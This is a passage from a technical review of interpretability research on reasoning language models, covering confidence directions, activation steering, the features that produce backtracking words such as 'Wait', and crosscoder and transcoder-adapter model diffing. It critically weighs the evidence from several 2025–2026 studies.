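The request for a rating came after that line break, so the model had evaluated its answer before it was asked to. The swap gave similar results in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations at the same position predict which errors a model can correct, but the model's stated confidence does not.

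However, stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a model will stop. Across all three models that Cheng and colleagues studied, its rank correlation with commitment was 0.15, out of a possible 0.59. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a direction in the activations that might be a better guide.

To get this confidence direction, they split the proposals at the median stated confidence and took the difference between the mean activations of 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence proposals, read at the end of the added sentence. The five benchmarks gave similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85 (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the model's behaviour, using the difference between the mean activations of final and earlier proposals,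 read at the last token of each proposal.

### Effects on the next word

A backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" immediately followed 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals and at most 2% of the final ones. The probability of such a word is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the choice between stopping and reconsidering. Cheng and colleagues added or subtracted each direction at the last token of 500 proposals, about half of them final, and measured how this probability changed. In a separate test, they did the same at the end of the confidence sentence and measured the change in stated confidence. The added or subtracted vector was as long as the average activation at that layer.

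| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word: subtracted / added | Stated confidence: subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +36 / −22 points | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +26 / −30 points | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | +42 / −22 points | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | +40 / −24 points | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill | Confidence | +40 / −34 points | −5.2 / +0.9 |
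| R1-Distill | Commitment | +43 / −38 points | −0.3 / +0.3 |

Each figure comes from the layer and source benchmark that worked best for that purpose. The confidence direction changes backtracking about as much as the commitment direction does, even though it was built without information about whether the model backtracked. But the commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. The gains in stated confidence understate this difference, since many proposals start near 9 and have little room to rise. Among the third of proposals with the lowest confidence, adding the confidence direction raised the rating by about 1.9 to 2.5.

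The two directions are also almost perpendicular. Near the layers where the confidence direction works best, their cosine similarity averages 0.028 and never exceeds 0.122. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score about as low.

The logit lens suggests how such different directions can have the same effect. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction promotes words such as "flawless" and "perfected", and its reverse promotes "questionable" and "uncertain". The words are similar in the other two models, though many are Chinese. The commitment direction instead corresponds to words of the next sentence. Its reverse promotes "However" and "But", and in Olmo 3 the direction itself promotes the opening characters of the tag that ends the reasoning. The commitment direction also stays effective up to the last layers, whereas the confidence direction works best in the middle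 layers and weakens later. This fits a process in which middle layers represent how good the answer looks and later layers turn that into a choice of word.

The asymmetry fits that order too, since changing a cause should change its effect but not the other way round. However, it could also arise because the next token at the end of the confidence sentence has to be a digit, so a direction that mainly promotes "But" or the closing tag would have little effect there. A fairer test would apply the commitment direction at the proposal, let the model continue writing, and then ask for its confidence.

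Cheng and colleagues ruled out two simpler accounts of the confidence direction. The first was that it captured only the probability of a backtracking word, which the confidence sentence could bring out indirectly. However, a direction built from that probability changed backtracking more than any other direction did, but changed stated confidence very little. The second was that the confidence direction represented position, because confidence tends to rise through a trace. When they chose high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions, the difference in position fell by 83%, but 89% of the effect on backtracking remained.

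### Effects on the rest of the trace

Changing one word doesn't necessarily change the outcome, because a model can skip "Wait" and still start another check. Cheng and colleagues therefore restarted the models from a proposal and steered every token the models wrote after it. The table covers restarts from proposals before the final one.

| Model | Direction added: tokens | Direction added: further proposals | Direction subtracted: tokens | Direction subtracted: further proposals |
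|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −1,906 | −6.2 | +3,472 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 | −618 | −2.0 | +2,183 | +4.9 |
| R1-Distill | −1,446 | −4.4 | +1,877 | +3.3 |
| Average | −1,323 | −4.2 | +2,511 | +4.8 |

Accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.2 points, partly because the strengths were chosen to keep it roughly steady. Doubling the strength of the subtraction in Qwen3 lowered accuracy by 41 points.

A small average change can also hide losses and gains that cancel out. When Olmo 3 had proposed a wrong answer to a problem it could solve on another attempt, 16% of unsteered continuations reached the right answer, compared with 11% when the confidence direction was added. When it had proposed a right answer to a problem it sometimes got wrong, adding the direction reduced the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer from 7% to 4%. More confidence thus made Olmo 3 more likely to stick with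 its answer, whether right or wrong.

Steering also changes what the models write. On one AIME problem, Olmo 3 proposed the correct answer, 107, then wrote that an olympiad problem might have a smaller answer. With the confidence direction added, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, and stopped. Subtracting the direction made Qwen3 reconsider a chemistry question that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

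Confidence shows up in the wording, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether confident wording alone would make a model stop. They took proposals that the model was about to backtrack from, and either replaced each one with a confident sentence or added a confident sentence after it. They compared this with steering the last token of the original proposal, and counted how often the reasoning ended within 128 tokens.

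| Intervention | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +3 points | +7 | +15 |
| Add a neutral sentence | +6 | +18 | +24 |
| Add a confident sentence | +16 | +27 | +44 |
| Steer towards confidence | +11 | +16 | +26 |

Adding a confident sentence ended more traces than steering did. But adding the neutral sentence, "So the answer is X", produced over half of that effect in Qwen3 and R1-Distill, so much of it comes from restating the answer, not from sounding sure. One of the three confident sentences, "Therefore, my final answer is X", also marks the answer as final. Steering was much better at preventing the backtracking word. In Qwen3 it lowered that word's probability by 70 percentage points, compared with 14 for the confident sentence.

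Steering was more effective than rewriting at making Qwen3 reconsider. Subtracting the direction at proposals where the model was about to finish reduced the share of traces that ended within 256 tokens by 28 percentage points. Replacing the proposal with a hedged one reduced the share by 16 points, and adding a hedged sentence reduced it by 5.

The methods above require knowing where the proposals are. Cheng and colleagues also steered from the first token of the trace, using a steering vector a tenth as long as the average activation. Traces became 15% shorter in Olmo 3, 8% shorter in Qwen3 and 20% shorter in R1-Distill. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but only to 79.2% when steering began after 5,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues suggest that extra confidence early on makes the model accept important steps that it should have revised.

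The AIME figure is weak evidence for that, because five points correspond to six of 120 traces and the confidence interval includes zero. Olmo 3's average loss of 2.3 points over all five benchmarks is better supported. The delay also didn't help everywhere. R1-Distill scored 63.3% on AIME without steering, 60.8% with steering from the start and 58.3% with the delay.

### Whether models use this direction on their own

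Like other steering results, these don't show that an unsteered model relies on the direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and cite *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), which proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. A model can receive only a limited number of different prompts, so its natural activations are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them has almost no chance of producing exactly another one.

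However, the theorem concerns exact matches, which even slight random noise would break. The distance from natural activations matters more. By that measure the single-token tests look doubtful, because their pushes were as long as the activation itself. It is more reassuring that a push one-tenth as long as the activation still shortened reasoning traces.

Unsteered activations provide more direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each proposal's activation points along the confidence direction and compared this with whether the model stopped at that proposal. The table gives the rank correlations, which can be at most 0.87.

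| Measure | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence direction | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Commitment direction | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the confidence direction tracks commitment to an answer better than the model's stated confidence does. The gap is widest in traces that end in a wrong answer, where stated confidence is almost unrelated to stopping (0.09 and −0.03) but the direction is still related to it (0.36 and 0.58). Some of this may reflect position in the trace, since the answer a model stops on is always the last one it proposes.

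In R1-Distill the correlation is zero. Cheng and colleagues note that the other two models went through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and they propose following the direction through training to see whether training strengthens the link. It plausibly could, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for stopping on a right answer, which could make stopping depend on the model's own confidence. A distilled model learns to stop where DeepSeek-R1 stopped, and DeepSeek-R1's confidence may have differed from its own.

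That explanation is based on one distilled model, and the models differ in other ways. R1-Distill's direction came from GSM8K, while the other two came from AIME. R1-Distill's direction still correlates with the probability of a backtracking word, at −0.46, compared with −0.68 in Olmo 3 and −0.60 in Qwen3. Both results could hold if R1-Distill often restates an answer confidently, without a "Wait", before it finally stops, because those earlier proposals would count as confident but not as final.

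In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied a parallel case outside reasoning traces. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. GPT-4o's confidence, which they first measured without that option, was a much better predictor of when the model would later decline to answer than the difficulty of the question was.

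Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence, with steering vectors at most 6% of the activation's length. But the steering direction was derived from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so it may partly represent the choice to decline. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from declining to the real answers, but that shift nearly determines the choice, so this finding has the same weakness. The unsteered result is therefore better evidence that a model uses its confidence, though only for short factual answers.

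### Doubt that the model writes down

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that models correct themselves in response to uncertainty they have expressed in words. On this account, a written "Wait" is a cause of self-correction, whereas so far it has been described as an effect of low confidence.

Kim and colleagues start from the premise that ordinary models often fail by "silent divergence", in which the work goes wrong but still reads smoothly, so no contradiction appears that could prompt a correction. They had GPT-5 find traces in which the model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. GPT-5 then sorted the corrections into two kinds. Reactive corrections follow a visible problem, such as a length that comes out negative, while proactive ones start from doubt alone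 or from a switch of approach without naming a fault.

Ordinary models corrected themselves in under 1% of their responses, nearly always reactively. In four reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), 22% to 35% of the corrected traces were proactive. GPT-5 judged that only 24% of the doubts came when the model was on a wrong path. Kim and colleagues argue that an unreliable warning is still better than none when an error leaves no visible sign.

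A model's uncertainty can influence what it writes before it appears in the text. Attention heads read earlier activations, which is how the confidence computed at a line break in Gemma 3 can affect a later rating without being written down. Internal uncertainty must also have some influence if it is to make the model write "Wait". Both points count against the most contentious step in the argument, that uncertainty has no influence until the model writes it down because the model generates each token from the text so far. They are consistent with a weaker claim, also compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, that internal confidence affects whether the model writes a doubt and the written doubt then makes a check more likely.

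Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough. Let H be the model's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. Suppose that while H is above a threshold η, the model expresses doubt at each step with probability at least ρ, and each doubt lowers H by at least δ. The expected number of steps until H falls to η is then at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

where H₀ is the starting uncertainty. With H₀ = 2, η = 0.5, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that is 300 steps.

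The proof depends almost entirely on the assumptions that every doubt is informative and that no step ever raises uncertainty. In the Cleisthenes example, however, the model became less sure when it thought of Pericles. H can also fall to zero on a wrong answer, because it measures the spread of the model's own predictions.

The experiments are more persuasive. Kim and colleagues took failed attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut them off at four points between 20% and 90% of the way through, and let the models continue. Inserting a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to the right answer in around 15% of cases. The insertion made the clearest difference late in the attempt, because without it the models almost never succeeded from the 90% point.

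A doubt can therefore trigger a correction even if it doesn't identify the mistake. But the researchers supplied the doubt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own doubts reflect its uncertainty. Because all the attempts were failures, it also doesn't show how often the same sentence would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. A comparison with an inserted sentence that expresses no doubt would help, since any interruption might make a model recheck its work.

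Suppressing expressions of doubt has the opposite effect. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes used phrases such as "hold on" instead. To prevent this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct traces, generated with an instruction not to express doubt. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7B version's fell from 50.0% to 30.0%.

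Some of that loss may come from the fine-tuning itself. Qwen3-8B-Base, which rarely expressed doubt to begin with, fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five problems to one. Fine-tuning each model on 800 of its ordinary traces would show how much of the loss is unrelated to doubt.

Some models also learn the habit quickly. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 800 traces from stronger reasoning models, in which "Wait" appeared an average of 77 times per trace. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base improved, and their AIME scores rose by a factor of up to 2.6. Other models of similar size and starting accuracy got worse. These models had given words like "Wait" very low probabilities in the training traces.

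## What makes a model write "Wait"

Steering towards low confidence makes a model more likely to write "Wait", but it doesn't show which parts of the network normally produce the word. Two studies of distilled models instead took places where the model was about to write "Wait" and measured which features contributed to it.

Both also relied on model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training. Base models like the ones in these studies rarely write "Wait", so training probably changed the parts that produce it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't identify the changed parts because it describes only one model.

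### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can learn a single set of features for two models. Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder turns the base model's activation a_B and the reasoning model's activation a_R into one list of feature activities:

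f = ReLU(E_B a_B + E_R a_R + e)

Here E_B, E_R and e are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from the same activities, with separate directions for each model:

a_B ≈ c_B + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

a_R ≈ c_R + f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

Feature k thus has a direction bₖ in the base model and a direction rₖ in the reasoning model. If bₖ has almost no length, the feature helps to describe only the reasoning model, and researchers usually class it as new. The standard measure compares the two lengths:

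Δₖ = ½ (1 + (|rₖ| − |bₖ|) / max(|rₖ|, |bₖ|))

A value near 1 means the feature is found only in the reasoning model, a value near 0 means it is found only in the base model, and a value around 0.5 means both models share it.

To keep most features inactive, the original version adds a penalty of λ Σ fₖ(|bₖ| + |rₖ|) to the reconstruction error. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that this penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways.

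One is "complete shrinkage", where the crosscoder shows a concept in only one model even though both have it. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1, and its concept adds a vector of length 2 to the reasoning model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. With λ = 0.5, minimizing the training objective shortens each direction by 0.25, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The reasoning model's direction shrinks to 1.75 and the base model's to zero.

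The other is "latent decoupling". If a concept has length 1 in both models, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) for a shared feature and λ + λ for two separate features, one for each model. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To find features wrongly classed as new, Minder and colleagues calculated which multiple of a feature's direction best fitted the base model's activations, then did the same for the fine-tuned model. If the first multiple is close to zero, the feature really is new. They applied this test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had classed as chat-only failed. Most chat-only features passed when the crosscoder instead used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest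 features in each batch of text and does not penalize the lengths of the directions. They saw similar effects in models fine-tuned for reasoning by reinforcement learning. Later studies such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) use BatchTopK because it mislabels fewer features.

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. They favour shared features because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026). In tests with known concepts, crosscoders learned the shared concepts before the exclusive ones. Reserving some features for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. The exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma,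 Bricken and colleagues) reports that these features tend to be active on a lot of text and to have several unrelated meanings.

Minder and colleagues point out that even a perfect crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned in fine-tuning from an old concept that has become active in new places. "Wait" could easily be the second kind.

### Features for and against "Wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. It read the residual stream after layer 15, about halfway through the network. They then scored every feature by its effect on "wait". If M is the total probability of all spellings of the word as the next token, the score of feature k is

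mₖ = M − (M with fₖ set to zero)

A positive score means that the feature makes "wait" more likely. They estimated the scores with the same kind of approximation as Venhoff and colleagues' attribution patching:

mₖ ≈ fₖ (rₖ · ∂M/∂a_R)

They averaged the scores over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

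The promoters are most active on words such as "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracks or checks its work. When Troitskii and colleagues inserted them into an unrelated prompt, the model was most likely to produce "Wait" and related words.

The suppressors are more varied. One is most active on the full stop at the end of a reasoning trace, and another on the final answer to a mathematics problem. Since M is a probability, any feature that makes a different next word more likely counts as a suppressor, so the group probably includes both features for concluding and features for continuing in other ways. All were measured at places where "wait" did come next, so they were active there but outweighed.

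More of the features that suppress "wait" than of those that promote it appeared only in the reasoning model. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that reasoning training leads the model to use many features to suppress "wait" as well as to produce it. But they used the original penalty, which makes features shared by both models look new, and they warn readers not to rely heavily on this classification.

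To see what the 100 features do, Troitskii and colleagues steered the model with each one in turn while it looked for three primes that add up to 100. They used ten strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the length of the activation, and let the model write up to 200 tokens each time. Increasing a promoter often produced nothing but "WaitWait…", and reversing it made "Wait" disappear. They guess that these features simply contribute to producing the word.

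Steering with suppressor features gave more interesting text. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its initial approach, expressed uncertainty or recalled loosely related facts. Steering some features in one direction made the model wrap up and answer, and the opposite direction made it keep looking for alternatives.

Some of these labels are generous. The "uncertainty" example keeps repeating "I don't know how many", and one of the "recall" examples drifts from prime numbers to a study about the US government. Both look at least partly like the model breaking down, which is likely when the added vector is longer than the activation. All 1,000 continuations also came from the same prompt.

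A second test steered four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems, this time for only the first 100 tokens because longer steering damaged the text. A language model scored each trace from 1 to 100 on how well it matched the intended behaviour.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median change in length | Match with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81% | | |
| 188 | Suppressor | 84% | +28% | 83 |
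| 744 | Suppressor | 81% | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | Suppressor | 79% | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Promoter | 61% | +45% | 36 |

Steering with the suppressors changed accuracy by only three problems in 100, which could easily be chance. All four features made the traces longer, whether they promote or suppress "wait". This could be because steering disturbs the model, which then needs extra text to recover. The experiment didn't include a comparison with random directions to rule this out.

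Troitskii and colleagues found features in the middle of the network that affect whether "wait" comes next, but they did not find what activates those features. They leave tracing the links between features in different layers to future work.

### A dictionary of the change

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced such links in another distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose base is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their method learns only what training changed, so it doesn't need to sort features into old and new.

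A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A **transcoder adapter** predicts only the difference between the outputs of two MLPs, the one from the base model and the one from the reasoning model:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

T(x) = D · ReLU(Ex + e) + d

Each row of E determines when a feature is active, and the matching column of D is what that feature adds to the residual stream. Hu and colleagues put an adapter with 8,192 features beside the MLP in each of the 28 layers, for a total of about 229,000 features. The rest of the network, including attention, came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained the adapters on 50,000 traces written by QwQ-32B to match the reasoning model's activations and next-token predictions while keeping few features active.

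If attention alone accounted for the reasoning behaviour, the adapters would explain little. To test this, Hu and colleagues also built a hybrid, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with all its MLPs replaced by the base model's. The table shows how often each version's most likely next token differed from that of the original R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Version | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
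| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fully retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapters average 0.1 active features per layer at each token, and the densest about 10. The last row is roughly the best result anyone could expect, because QwQ-32B's traces differ from those R1-Distill learned from.

Without the adapters, the hybrid hardly reasons, writing about 1,200 tokens per answer and solving 5% of the problems on AIME 2025. With them, it writes traces as long as R1-Distill's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on AIME, and typically recovers 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training added.

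The copy is less stable than the original, though. Hu and colleagues did most of their analysis with adapters that average 1.4 active features. With these adapters, 18% of the copy's answers on AIME 2025 became repetitive and had to be cut short, compared with none of the original's.

GPT-5-mini, a language model, sorted 7,000 of the features by the passages where they were most active and the words they promote. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, responding to punctuation or common words, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning models. Some of these promote words like "Wait", some respond to particular phrases, and a few respond to a stage of the work, such as revisiting an assumption. Among ordinary MLP neurons, 3% fell into this category in both the base and the reasoning model.

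Hu and colleagues cautiously suggest that reasoning training may work more by adding domain knowledge than by adding machinery for reasoning. The count only weakly supports this. A feature's strongest examples show where it is active but not what it does, and a feature active on an equals sign might help check the equation. Nearly all the text was mathematics, code or science, so many features would be most active on technical content whatever they did. The count also weights every feature equally, although a small group controlled more than half the length of the traces.

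### The "Wait" after a correct answer

Hu and colleagues found that small group using an attribution graph, a diagram of estimates of how much each part of a model contributed to an output. *Circuit Tracing* builds such graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with more interpretable approximations and tracing the computation through them. Hu and colleagues' graph covers only the change the adapter makes to the base model. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the adapter features and the possible next tokens. Influence can pass between nodes through the base model's MLPs, but the graph does not break down what happens inside them.

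The main example is the first problem of AIME 2025, which asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model with adapters wrote that the two bases are 21 and 49 and their sum is 70. This answer is correct, but the most likely next word was "Wait".

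The largest contributions to "Wait" came from **hesitation output features**, which directly promote words like it. Very few other adapter features fed into these, and those that did were mainly **template features**, which are active only on the formatting tokens around the user's message and at the start of the model's reply. The rest of the input to the output features came directly from the text's tokens, through the base model's MLPs. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also contributed to the new "Wait". Hu and colleagues attribute this to induction, the tendency of language models to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

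The graph contains no adapter feature that checks the answer or expresses uncertainty, and the token "70" contributes almost nothing. Graphs for other "Wait"s looked similar, including some in the middle of the reasoning and one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

### Removing and adding the features

A few graphs can't show that the same two groups of features are responsible for hesitation in general, so Hu and colleagues collected every adapter feature of either kind. They counted a feature as an output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promotes most, and as a template feature if at least 80% of its strongest examples were at the same formatting position. They found 4,812 output features and 811 template features. These 5,623 features make up 2.4% of the total.

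Removing a group from the adapters tests whether hesitation needs it, and adding it to the hybrid tests whether it is enough.

| Version | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 |
| Without output features | 1.5 |
| Without output or template features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid alone | near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

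Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Hu and colleagues admit that the result of removing the output features isn't surprising, since they had picked features that promote these words.

The template features hardly promote "wait" by themselves, yet they raise its frequency from 1.5 to 8.2 when the output features are present. Because the formatting is the same in every prompt, they can't carry information about how the solution is going. They probably act as a constant signal that the model is writing a reasoning trace. An output feature is active only when its total input is above zero. Suppose its fixed offset is −1.2 and the text so far supplies between 0 and 1, so the feature is never active. If the template features add 0.5, it becomes active whenever the text supplies more than 0.7. The template features would then make "wait" easier to trigger throughout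 the trace, but the text would still determine where it appears.

Something similar occurs in chat models. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on formatting tokens. They also ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations. Restoring the chat model's own activations at only the formatting tokens brought the output about as close to normal as adding the more chat-specific half of the features they compared.

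The hybrid with both groups writes "wait" more often than the model with all the adapter features. Hu and colleagues found that adding another 5,000 features, which tend to be active just before hesitation words, brings the rate back to normal without changing the length of the traces. They suggest that these features vary the wording, so that the model doesn't always use "wait".

Removing both groups also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Traces became less than half as long on four benchmarks. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics sets. The drop is 18 correct answers out of 300 attempts. Because those attempts cover only 30 problems, the true loss could be much larger or smaller.

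The adapters only imitate R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so Hu and colleagues also suppressed the features in the real model by subtracting them. The result carried over, though less cleanly. Subtracting the features at half strength shortened the traces, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy than in the imitation, but doing so at full strength made the text incoherent.

None of this shows that the features do more than produce words. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) shortens traces more simply, by forbidding "wait", "hmm", "check" and similar words while the model writes. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) lowers the scores of 50 such tokens in compressed versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This maintained or improved accuracy, while penalizing 50 random tokens had a negligible effect. Hu and colleagues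 did not test whether removing the features has the same effect on the traces as forbidding the words. If it does, the words the features promote would fully explain their role.

### The missing check

If no feature checks the sum and "70" hardly matters, the model may have learned to write "Wait" after stating an answer. That could well be true of this "Wait", since the model had already solved the problem and there was no error to find. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the probability of the answer jumps, when the model is often still exploring, from one that comes after, when the model usually double-checks or sums up. The "Wait" after "70" looks like the second kind.

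But a working error detector would be inactive on a correct answer, so a correct answer is a poor place to look for one. A better test would compare two graphs for the same trace, one with the original sum of 70 and one with the sum changed to 72. If the altered number contributed to "Wait" and the correct one did not, the model would be responding to the mistake. Hu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

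Other evidence suggests that the comparison would find something. In the informal patching experiment on the same model, a single direction carried most of the effect of an altered number on words like "Wait", so some part of the model must respond to the altered number before the word appears. Nobody seems to have tested whether the hesitation output features read that direction.

The response could lie in two places that the adapters don't describe. One is the base model's MLPs. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, training would only have had to connect that information to the word "Wait". The graph would then show influence passing from the tokens to the output features, with no separate feature for the existing check. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a direction taken from a base model can make its distilled version backtrack.

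The other is attention. Every version in these experiments except the base model has R1-Distill's attention heads. The hybrid shows that the changes to attention aren't enough to produce hesitation, but they could still be needed to determine when it occurs. Attribution methods of this kind also usually treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they can trace what a head copies from an earlier token but not how a token affects where the head attends. The check in the Countdown model depends on that effect, because its heads attend to the target when it matches the number just written. A graph could therefore show almost no influence from "70" even if a head had compared it with something.

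For the same reason, "base-model representations" is a slightly misleading name for the input to the output features. The tokens pass through the base model's MLPs but R1-Distill's attention before reaching these features. Hu and colleagues recomputed when each adapter feature would be active, and the results agreed much better with activations from R1-Distill than with those from the base model.

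The experiments count against the idea that training built a new checker in the MLPs and that "Wait" depends on it. The graphs show no such feature, and the hybrid writes "wait" often with only the output and template features added. However, we can't tell from how often it writes the word whether it does so in the right places. The full model might write "wait" mostly after errors and the hybrid almost at random.

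Kou and colleagues' test with planted errors could settle this, because it measures timing separately from frequency. It uses a score from the study of perception:

d′ = z(share of "wait"s after an error) − z(share after correct steps)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so d′ is zero if the model writes "wait" equally often in both cases. The base version of Olmo 3 wrote the word after 47.1% of the solutions with a planted error and 19.9% of those without, which gives a d′ of 0.77. It showed this difference before any reinforcement learning, though its developers had included reasoning traces late in its pretraining. Reinforcement learning alone raised d′ to 1.29. Nobody has yet run the test on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without the adapter features.

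## Whether reasoning training adds new mechanisms or reuses old ones

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already tell correct arithmetic from incorrect arithmetic, reasoning training only had to connect that ability to the word "Wait". Other accounts of what the training does make different predictions about the base model. Suppose a model has just written "17 × 6 = 92" and should backtrack.

- **New mechanisms.** Training builds the part that detects the error, or the part that reopens the calculation. The base model lacks it, so no push on the base model's activations should produce useful checks. A comparison of the two models should turn up new components that the behaviour depends on.
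- **Rewiring.** The base model already represents something relevant, for example that the last step looks doubtful, but nothing turns this into a check. Training adds the connection. A direction taken from the base model should then cause backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.
- **Timing.** The base model can already check its work but rarely does so at the right moments, and training teaches it when. Pushing the base model towards a check at well-chosen moments should then bring most of the benefit.

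Reasoning training may add new mechanisms for some behaviours and reuse old ones for others. This may also depend on whether the model learned from rewards or from another model's traces.

### A direction the base model already has

Ward and colleagues tested the rewiring account on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Both models then read these traces, and the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from each model's activations at layer 10. They used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence, which usually covers the start of the previous sentence. Directions from this window worked better than directions from the backtracking sentence, and the window excludes the "Wait" that opens that sentence.

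The base model's direction made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as well as the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. This is what the rewiring account predicts. It counts against the timing account for this behaviour, because under that account, steering the base model along the right direction should have been enough to make it backtrack.

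The directions in the base model and the fine-tuned model have a cosine similarity of 0.74, far higher than random directions would have. But fine-tuning leaves much of the base model intact, so almost any property of a text would probably have similar directions in both models. The similarity shows that training kept the representation. The steering results provide the evidence that the two models use it differently.

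As the logit lens showed, the direction doesn't cause backtracking by promoting the hesitation words. Directions from the distilled model's later layers promote these words but are worse at causing backtracking.

The direction had a much stronger effect than plain noise or the other comparison vectors. But the noisy model's text still seemed coherent, so the distilled model may write "Wait" in response to many kinds of disturbance.

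The direction gives false alarms and misses some cases as a detector of backtracking, and it needs a moderate strength to have any effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals the model combines. In a shorter account of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues interpret the direction as a concept that the base model tracks but only the reasoning model uses for backtracking, though they don't know what the concept is.

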